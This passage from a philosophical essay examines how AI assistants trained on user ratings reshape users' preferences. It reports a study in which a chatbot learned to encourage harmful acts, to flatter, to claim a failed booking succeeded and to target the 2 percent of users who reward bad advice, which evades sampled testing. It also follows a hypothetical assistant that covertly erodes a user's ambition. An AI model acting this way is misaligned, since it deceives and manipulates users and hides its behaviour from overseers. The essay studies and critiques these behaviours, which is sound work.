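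Bob's case is easier than it looks, because conspiracy theories are mostly false. We could separate his beliefs from his preferences and ask what he would want if he had the facts right, an option that Carroll and colleagues mention. That might resolve Bob's case, but it helps less with Diana's, because she already knows that exercise is good for her. Georgia wasn't mistaken about salaries or vacancies either, but she came to care more about one fact and less about another.

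Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have a fixed set of true preferences underneath the changing ones that a system could aim at instead. They also point out that we couldn't find such preferences without an accurate account of how each person's answers depart from what she really wants, which nobody has. Better measurement alone won't remove the difficulty, because it remains even in their model, where the system has perfect knowledge of every score a person might ever give.

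They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. That is true, and a decent friend would probably handle both Bob and Diana well. But a friend, unlike an AI trained on ratings, doesn't try thousands of approaches and keep whichever is rated best.

### Training on thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a chatbot do roughly that in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, hold four kinds of conversation with users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs up and less of what earned a thumbs down.

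In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked being told to go ahead. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged them. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever views they seemed to hold, however extreme. In a third setting, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Admitting this got bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a poor idea. In the fourth setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

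Not all real users like bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy conversations with a population in which only 2 percent of users would reward it. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information, and gave them bad advice and everyone else sensible answers. Someone who tests a chatbot by sampling its conversations could easily miss this, because the problem appears with only 2 percent of users.

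Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the data. The harmful behaviour hardly declined, but the chatbot did better on standard safety tests.
- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking conversations, however, it stopped the chatbot from lying and led it to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to spot.

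Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to distinguish the manipulative chatbots from the original. When the researchers let one of the manipulative chatbots write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this reasoning may not be what produced the reply.

All the users were simulated, and in the experiment on trying something harmful, the researchers assumed that people who went ahead would enjoy it. The chatbots were small, though larger ones of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. Most importantly for the circularity argument, the conversations lasted only a turn or two. When the researchers trained on conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the chatbot wasn't noticeably more harmful. So the experiments show that a system will find ways to raise its ratings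 without serving the people who give them, but not that it will learn to give people new preferences over months because doing so increases its reward later, as the theorem about long horizons describes.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar problems with user ratings in a working product. Its developers built models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation. In a small study, the predictions agreed well with the developers' usual measure of quality, but the developers found them unsuitable as a direct training target because a chatbot could score well for the wrong reasons. Users rarely reward a clarifying question and often reward the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so flattery scored well. Some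 uses, such as romantic role-play, also have a different share of positive ratings than others, so a model could predict ratings from the type of conversation without judging the answer.

After an unsuccessful attempt, the developers kept the predictions only as one extra score for ranking possible answers. This sensible compromise reduces the pressure on the ratings but doesn't remove it.

### Lock-in without an incentive

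The systems discussed so far change people because training rewards them for doing so, or because the change accompanies something else that training rewards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) shows how an assistant could hold people back just by remembering them accurately.

An AI assistant might learn that a father leaves the school run to his wife, and plan his mornings around that. If his friends and colleagues have since started to expect fathers to share such tasks, and he is slowly starting to agree, each morning's plan will fit his earlier preferences and pull him slightly back towards them.

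In the simplest version of the model, V is the user's values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and E is the values that would suit his society, which move at a steady pace. At each step:

- V changes by α(M − V) + w(E − V)
- M changes by λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of him, w is how quickly he adapts to society, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", which is confusing because it measures influence on the user. In the long run, the user trails society by (α + λ) / (λw) steps.

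The paper's default settings are 0.1 for α, 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w. At these settings, the assistant's pull puts the father 40 steps behind instead of 20. If α rises to 0.5, he is 120 steps behind. Faster updating reduces the lag to 24 steps if λ is 0.5 and α stays at 0.1.

The assistant's picture of him lags 1/λ steps behind him, which is 10 steps on the default settings, whatever the value of α. A developer who checked how well the assistant matched its user would therefore get the same result whether the assistant was doubling the user's own lag or multiplying it by six. The problem of uninformative satisfaction arises here too, even though nobody trained this system to seek satisfaction.

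How well the assistant matches his values also affects whether he keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people rely on an assistant more when it fits their values, whether or not those values still fit the world. When society's values shifted suddenly by a large amount in their simulations, people with a weak pull from their assistants recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull stayed far out of step with the new values and kept using their assistants heavily. The paper calls this a "trust trap". Flattery makes it worse by hiding from users how out of date the assistant's picture is.

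The model contains no data about people, and its pessimistic results come partly from its assumptions. It assumes that society's current values would serve each person best, so anything that slows people's adaptation counts as a harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society can be morally necessary. If the father's friends were becoming less involved with their children, the model would still put him 40 steps behind, even though his children would benefit from the lag.

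## By what standard can a change in someone's preferences be judged?

Whether the father in that model should catch up with his friends depends on whose values are better, which the equations can't determine. Enhancement raises the same problem. Suppose a couple choose genes that make their daughter unusually compliant, and at twenty she sincerely thanks them. Her gratitude is poor evidence that they treated her well, because a compliant daughter would thank her parents for almost anything.

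Tomer Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, includes compliance among the traits that parents might one day choose for a child, and concludes that the child's later approval can't by itself show that the choice served her interests. Fekete isn't neutral, since he answers yes to his own title and is chief science officer of brain.space, which develops technology for measuring and modelling brain activity. His account is still useful because it raises a problem for the technology he hopes for. He imagines devices that control brain activity precisely enough to change what someone feels and wants. A person who used one to escape distress might no longer care about things she once loved, and be perfectly content with that. He writes that her contentment is "part of the outcome to be judged, not an independent audit of ...".

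Gratitude for an intervention is suspect when the intervention changes the standards by which the person judges it. We have no reason to discount the thanks of a man who can see again after an operation, because the surgeon didn't change the standards by which he judges the result.

### An architect who wants less

Ruth is thirty-four, works for a large architecture firm and wants to open her own practice. She enters competitions at night, sleeps badly and rates her life at 5 out of 10. The company that makes her AI assistant trains it on how satisfied users say they are at the end of each day. Ruth's ratings go up when the assistant mentions what she already has and down when it brings up her business plan, so it learns to talk about her colleagues and steady salary and to stop mentioning the plan. It never tells her anything false. Two years later she has given up the idea of a practice.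 She sleeps well, rates her life at 8 and is glad to have stopped striving.

In *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, Jon Elster (2016) uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He asks why satisfying people's wants should be the criterion of justice when what they can get has already shaped what they want. Someone who counted only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since he no longer wants them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. Ruth's are a little different, because she could have had her practice, and her wants adapted instead to what earned the assistant a good rating. But her 8 out of 10 is still a weak defence of the assistant, just as the fox's indifference is a weak defence of whoever kept him from the grapes.

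Wanting less isn't always a mistake, though. Elster opens the chapter with La Fontaine's version of the fable, in which La Fontaine ends by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. Elster also quotes S.-C. Kolm's remark that the fox would have been a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes. Plenty of people spend years trying to become as contented as Ruth. Anyone who thinks the assistant wronged her has to either defend the assumption that ambition is better than contentment or explain the wrong without relying on it.

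### Asking Ruth, before or after

Ruth never agreed to lose her ambition, and she would have refused if the assistant had asked her in the first month. Presumed consent may help with children, but the assistant could have asked Ruth. A rule against changing what adults want without their prior consent would therefore have protected her.

The rule is weak because she would have been deciding about a life she hadn't lived. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. Becoming a parent is a common example. Someone may decide against children to keep her free evenings, though she might have cared very little about them once she had a child. Fekete compares an adult judging a radically enhanced life to a toddler judging whether research or raising a family makes an adult's life worth living. The toddler lacks both information and the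 experience that would give it meaning. Ruth knows far more than a toddler, but if she has been anxious since she was a student, she may not know what she is turning down.

Asking her afterwards has the opposite fault. In 2019 L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein criticised a popular test for nudges, which is whether the people nudged judge themselves better off. According to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's account of their objection, a nudge into a transformative experience will often pass this test only because it has changed the values by which the person judges it. Ruth's approval of her assistant has the same fault.

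Asking for a more considered kind of approval doesn't help much. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did. If this higher-level wish were what mattered, she would become more autonomous by learning to want to wash the dishes. Most of us would think she had become less autonomous, because her upbringing produced the higher-level wish too. Ruth may likewise have come to disapprove of ambition as well as losing her own.

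Requiring both consent and endorsement would exclude the assistant as described, but it would still allow some troubling changes. Suppose Ruth had asked the assistant to make her less anxious, and she is pleased with the result. She consented beforehand and approves afterwards, but she has also lost wants she never agreed to give up. Fekete has a similar worry about people who seek relief from grief and then care less about the person they lost. To rule out such cases, consent would have to cover the particular wants a person was going to lose, and hardly any change would meet that standard. For example, someone whose friend drags her to a choir rehearsal may end up loving it, but she agreed only to what she expected to be one dull evening.

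Pettigrew argues that both selves should have a say. He reached this view after wondering for a long time whether to adopt a child, and he sets it out in full in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018). In his view, someone facing such a decision should think of herself as a collective of selves with different values. In a simple version for Ruth, each self scores the life she would be part of, and we take a weighted average of the scores.

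| | Earlier Ruth's score | Later Ruth's score | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaves her ambitious | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The assistant makes her content | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

The contented life scores higher whenever earlier Ruth has less than 60 percent of the weight, so it wins if the two selves are weighted equally. This is fairer than ignoring one of them, but someone still has to choose the weights. Weighting each self by how long she lasts would favor an assistant that changes people as early as possible, since Ruth may live for two years with her ambition fading and for forty without it. Pettigrew has also applied the idea to nudges, where somebody else does the choosing. In such cases, whoever makes the change also creates the later self who approves of it. The scores also have to be comparable, which was already a difficulty for the objectives that Carroll and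 colleagues tested on Bob.

### Asking a better-informed Ruth

Perhaps we should consult an improved Ruth, who knows all the relevant facts and reasons without mistakes, rather than either of the actual Ruths. This works well when a person's wants have changed only because of what they believe, as with Bob and his conspiracy theories. For this reason, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts informed preferences as a partial solution.

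But the assistant told Ruth nothing false, so her earlier and later selves could know all the same facts and still disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that when values change through drift, deliberate choice or transformation, the new values needn't be better informed or more rational than the old.

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. Roughly, a very capable AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agree. For a single person, the result depends a lot on where the extrapolation begins. The earlier Ruth wishes she were bolder and the later Ruth wishes she were calmer still, so extrapolating from each could take them further apart. They might converge if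 they both thought for long enough, but nobody has shown that they would. Extrapolating the whole of humanity probably wouldn't help either, since people may never agree about how ambitious an architect ought to be. Unlike her assistant, an AI that did nothing where it found no agreement would at least have left Ruth alone.

Someone also has to define what counts as an improvement. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that theories of corrected or "laundered" preferences rely on judgements from outside the theory about what counts as full information, or which conditions make a choice unreliable. Ruth wants her practice most at midnight before a competition deadline, and doubts it most on the second day of a holiday. Whether the deadline or the holiday distorts her judgement depends on whether hard work or rest better reveals what people care about, and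 a more detailed record of her preferences wouldn't settle that.

### Goods that count whether or not she wants them

If Ruth's wants are an unreliable standard, we could judge her life by her capabilities, meaning what she is really able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum compare people's lives this way, partly because people get used to deprivation. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that someone who has adapted to bad circumstances can feel better than those circumstances warrant.

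Such a measure is attractive for judging AI because the assistant can't raise Ruth's score just by improving her mood. If she has let her professional registration lapse and lost touch with every possible client, she has fewer options, however cheerful she is. But suppose she has kept up her registration and contacts out of habit, and could open the practice next month but doesn't want to. Her capabilities are intact, so by this measure the assistant hasn't made her worse off. Judging the change by abilities that are useful in almost any life, such as Savulescu's all-purpose goods, gives the same result, since Ruth has lost no ability. Her self-control may even have improved now that she sleeps.

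Adding achievement to the list of goods would not settle the question, because any list that includes achievement will also include health and friendship, and Ruth has gained in both. Somebody would still have to weigh her better sleep against the unbuilt houses. Kolm's Buddhist and the judges of an architecture prize would weigh these goods very differently, and people disagreed about this long before AI assistants existed.

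Lists of goods do better with extreme cases. In experiments from the 1950s and 1960s that Fekete describes, rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, and some neglected their food to do it. We don't need a theory of a rat's true preferences to see that something has gone wrong when it starves itself. But Fekete also describes a 1981 finding that the neglect occurred when rats had access for only a short session each day, and disappeared when they had the lever and the food all day. The rats' seemingly fixed preference for the lever over food was partly a result of how the experimenters had arranged the choice. Ruth, too, made her daily choices in an arrangement that someone else had designed.

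### How the change came about

Philosophers have argued at length about whether it can be rational to choose to change one's own values, but Pettigrew (2021) writes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that they have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy. Nora Ammann, whose work Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on, addresses that gap by asking whether a change was legitimate. Ammann judges legitimacy by how the change happened, not by whether the new values are good.

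Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One man is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he hears what a friend hears in it. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but only her case seems wrong. According to Ammann, the difference is that the man directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. A third person picks up the taste from a recommender system that keeps serving videos about jazz, and Ammann thinks this case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

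Ruth is worse off than the third listener, who had no view about jazz to begin with. She had a goal, she had told the assistant about it, and the assistant led her away from it. She could have told it to stop, but she didn't know it was doing this. Suppose instead that Ruth had begun to doubt whether she wanted a practice, had said so, and had spent a year without competitions to find out. She might have ended up just as content, and few people would object. Ammann also thinks obstructing a legitimate change can be a harm. In this version, the assistant would have wronged her if it had kept reminding her every morning of what she wanted at thirty-four.

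We can judge the process that changed someone's preferences without deciding whether ambition is good. An assistant that had secretly made a contented woman restless would fail for the same reason as Ruth's. A developer can also inspect the process before the change is complete, but the person's endorsement comes only afterward.

Like Christman's test, Colburn's concerns the history of a desire, but it is more exact and covers only one way a process can go wrong. Colburn calls an influence covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as she doesn't know about it. He argues that covert influence undermines autonomy because the person isn't deciding for herself what is valuable. Suppose a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream on the screen, each for a single frame, and people in the audience leave wanting some. They think they want it because it is nice. If the manager told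 them about the flashes, some would find other reasons to buy ice cream and others would disown the craving, but either way the flashes could no longer be the whole explanation. The test also distinguishes the fox from someone who knows what she can't have and deliberately trains herself to want something else, since she can succeed while knowing exactly what she is doing.

We can apply this to Ruth. The assistant's remarks about her salary probably wouldn't have worked nearly as well if it had added each time that it was mentioning the salary because calm users give higher ratings. If so, its influence was covert, and her new contentment isn't fully her own, however pleasant it is.

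However, the strongest kinds of influence could pass Colburn's test most easily, because an influence that keeps working after the person has learned about it isn't covert in his sense. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found, for example, that warning people about a biased writing assistant didn't protect them from it. Colburn avoids the worst of this problem by claiming only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, not sufficient. Ammann's question about whether the person can change course covers part of what the test misses, because a person who knows about an influence and still can't resist it can no longer change course.

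Process can't be all that matters either. Edelman and colleagues mention the move from accepting slavery to rejecting it. Most of us think this was progress because the new values were better, and would still think so if some people had changed their minds for poor reasons. Some good changes also require people to give up the power to stop halfway, as when a man asks his sister to lock up the whisky for six weeks and ignore him if he begs for it. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point that needs testing against cases from parenting and education. The account is hardest to apply to small children, who direct very little of what changes them.

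Fekete doesn't choose between the earlier and the later judge. He wants their disagreement to stay open to reconsideration during the change, and thinks nobody should continue an intervention that the person refuses. A record like the one suggested for Georgia, but with Ruth's reasons in her own words, would help keep the disagreement open. It wouldn't prove either Ruth right, but the later Ruth would at least know there had been an argument.

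### What would a developer measure?

Some researchers have already had to write such a standard. Sharma and colleagues used a model to search conversations with Claude for people whose value judgements Claude had distorted. They told the model to look for shifts that the user doesn't endorse or that conflict with her "authentic values", and added that some shifts are appropriate, because people refine their values through reflection and dialogue. Ruth endorses her shift, but whether it conflicts with her authentic values depends on which Ruth is the authentic one, and the model would have had to decide that from a single conversation.

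Kanwal and Tran propose following people over time instead. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. They also set five limits within which a system may try to make a person's life go well. The table applies these limits to Ruth, assuming that her beliefs stayed accurate and that she kept her registration and contacts.

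| Limit | What a developer would measure | Ruth's result | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | How often the layers of her preferences recommend different actions | Better than before | How much inner conflict is acceptable |
| Reflective endorsement | How much she regrets the whole course of events, by the values she has at the end | No regrets | When the end is |
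| Bounded influence | How far her preferences are from where they would otherwise have been | Far away | The point of comparison and the size of the limit |
| Epistemic integrity | Whether the factual beliefs behind her preferences have become less accurate | No change | What evidence to trust |
| Empowerment | How much control she keeps over her future when the system is unsure what she wants | Little change | Which options are worth keeping |

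Inner coherence gives the most surprising result, because by this standard the assistant improved Ruth's preferences. Her ambition used to conflict with her wish to go to bed, and the assistant ended the conflict by removing the ambition. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a person who works long hours to support a family and neglects the family as a result. They suggest changing the working hours so that they serve the commitment to the family again. But their formula adds up only the disagreement between layers, so a system that talks the person out of caring about the family would score just as well.

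The limit on influence is the only one that Ruth's assistant clearly breaks. Suppose she would have kept giving her ambition 70 points out of 100 without the assistant, but with it she gives 2 points less each month. The gap between the two scores is 2 points after one month and 24 after a year. Kanwal and Tran cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps so far. If the caps were 10 and 60, the assistant would break the first in the sixth month, when the gap reached 12, and the second in the eighth, when the sum reached 72. The first cap, as written, limits how far Ruth has moved, although Kanwal and Tran mean it to control how fast people change. An assistant that worked at half the speed would therefore break it too, only later.

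These figures depend on what would have happened without the assistant. If Ruth would have burned out in the spring and given up her plans anyway, the gap is small. Kanwal and Tran say the right comparison varies, and for an educational system might be a human tutor. They concede that people already on a harmful path, such as addiction, should not be compared with how they would have been if left alone. Someone who thinks Ruth's ambition was making her ill will say this applies to her. A developer who compared the assistant's users with similar people who don't have it would again learn only its average effect, not its effect on Ruth.

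Edelman and colleagues would object to recording Ruth's ambition as a number, because a fall from 70 to 46 looks the same whether she has decided on reflection that her ambition matters less or has merely stopped thinking about it. They argue for "thick models of value", which represent why people want things and how their values support one another, and try to leave out impulses, addictions and slogans. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence without determining what anyone says.

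Klingefjord and colleagues, for example, developed a method that defines a value by what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. A language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some first wanted it to tell her what the Bible says. When the interviewer asked them to reflect, they turned out to care about whether she could talk to mentors she trusted and how the choice fitted with her own faith. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another in such a situation would have become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map of which values people thought wisest. In a representative sample, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

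A developer could interview Ruth in the same way at the start and after two years. Suppose she first says she looks for chances to design buildings people will love, and to be her own boss. If she later says she can design such buildings at the firm and no longer minds having a boss, she has kept what she cared about most and dropped something that got in its way. Edelman and colleagues could count this as an improvement, because they say one value may improve on another by correcting an error or omission in it. If she no longer mentions buildings at all, she has probably lost something, but a satisfaction score would not distinguish this case from the first.

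The approach still depends on contested values in two places. First, someone has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues suggest leaving out anything that is only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth, but some people think building a business from nothing is worth doing for its own sake. Second, someone has to judge which Ruth is wiser, and if Ruth does, her later self is again judging itself. The 89 percent shows that people can accept such a process as fair, which matters a good deal, but it isn't evidence that the winning values were wiser. The interviewer is also an AI system that might put ideas into people's heads. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, and say it is an open question how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation.

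Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the developer should judge the assistant's conduct by the standards of its job. They don't object to training a system on preferences for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people know how to weigh price against quality, but they think a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. It should admit that it doesn't fully know what the person values. When she faces a hard choice, it should help her understand the options without pretending to know which is better, and it should give more weight to her values than to her passing requests. A good human assistant who thought Ruth's plan was ruining her health would tell her so but keep booking the meetings.

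Here a developer would measure how well human reviewers think the system's behaviour meets those standards. Developers already do something similar. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who rate chatbots' answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than reporting what they would want for themselves. But reviewers usually see one answer at a time, and every message Ruth received was kind and accurate. They would have to read several months of messages to notice that the business plan had disappeared.

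The original problem remains under this ideal, because a good assistant lets a person's values change only in "normatively acceptable" ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Ammann for what those might be. They want the people affected to negotiate the details and look for standards that nobody could reasonably reject. This has an advantage over trying to agree on how much ambition is worth. An ascetic and a property developer could both accept that an assistant shouldn't quietly work against a goal its user has given it, though they would never agree about whether Ruth is better off.

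Negotiation has risks of its own. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that asking communities to work out and communicate their values burdens them, and that the results may depend on whether they have the social infrastructure to do it. Adaptive preferences add another difficulty. If assistants like Ruth's become common before anyone negotiates the rules for them, many of the people with the most reason to complain will be content and won't take part in the negotiation.
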